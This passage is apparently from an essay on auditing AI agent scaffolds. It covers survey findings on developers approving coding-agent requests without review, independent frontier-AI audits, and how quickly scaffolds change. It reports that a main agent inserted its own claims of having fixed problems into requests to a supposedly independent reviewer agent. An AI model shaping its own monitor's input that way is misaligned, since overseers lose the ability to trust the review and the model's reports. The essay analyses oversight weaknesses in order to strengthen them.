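An audit of an approval gate can show that somebody clicked "accept", but not that they read the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

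Many commands are harmless, so approving some actions without much thought is reasonable. But 21 percent of respondents often did so when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. Only 20 percent of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so few could go back and check what they had approved.

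Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make respondents more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

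If staff approve every request, a gate that holds each refund until someone clicks meets the specification but doesn't prevent improper refunds. The shop could check for this by occasionally sending staff a fake refund request that they should reject.

A second model's review may not be independent of the first model. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a separate agent reviewed each document and was supposed to receive only the document's location and its stage in the process. But in 39 of the 81 recorded review requests, the main agent added its own text, including claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

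### Independent auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, using information the companies don't publish. The audits would cover whole organisations, including AI systems a company uses only internally. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business from these audits.

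The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to change their conclusions.

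Auditors would need access to models, training processes, governance records and staff. To check a scaffold's documented safety properties, they would most need its source code, the settings in use and the logs, which outsiders rarely get. Zhu and colleagues studied Claude Code using an unofficial copy of the source that someone had recovered from a published package.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep source code and security details secret, since both can help competitors and attackers. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and penetration testers under strict terms. An AI company could let a few auditors read the most sensitive parts on its premises and publish only a summary. This seems workable, but readers of the summary would have to trust the auditor's choice of what to include.

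Cost is a harder objection, partly because an auditor paid by the company under audit has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for other ways of paying auditors, and for a body that audits them. Sharing the work would help smaller businesses. One audit of a framework that 300 companies use could show all of them that its step counter restarts, although each company would still have to trace the tools it had added.

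Legal duties could make companies pay for more checking, but existing ones don't necessarily require them to compare a product's documented promises with its code. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which Zabolotnii cites, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, and monitoring how a product performs is a different task from making that comparison.

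Scaffolds change quickly, which affects every kind of audit. In April 2026, Barbaste and colleagues described two safety mechanisms in Codex. When they examined it again in July, they found four layers, including a model that reviews approval requests, so they withdrew a contrast they had drawn with Claude Code. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose specifying the conditions under which each finding holds, having it lapse automatically when those conditions change, and monitoring continuously between full audits.

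A finding that every large refund at the shop waits for approval could stop being true whenever a developer adds a tool that can contact the payment service. Rerunning the removal tests with each release would take little effort, but someone would still have to trace the new tool and write a test for it.
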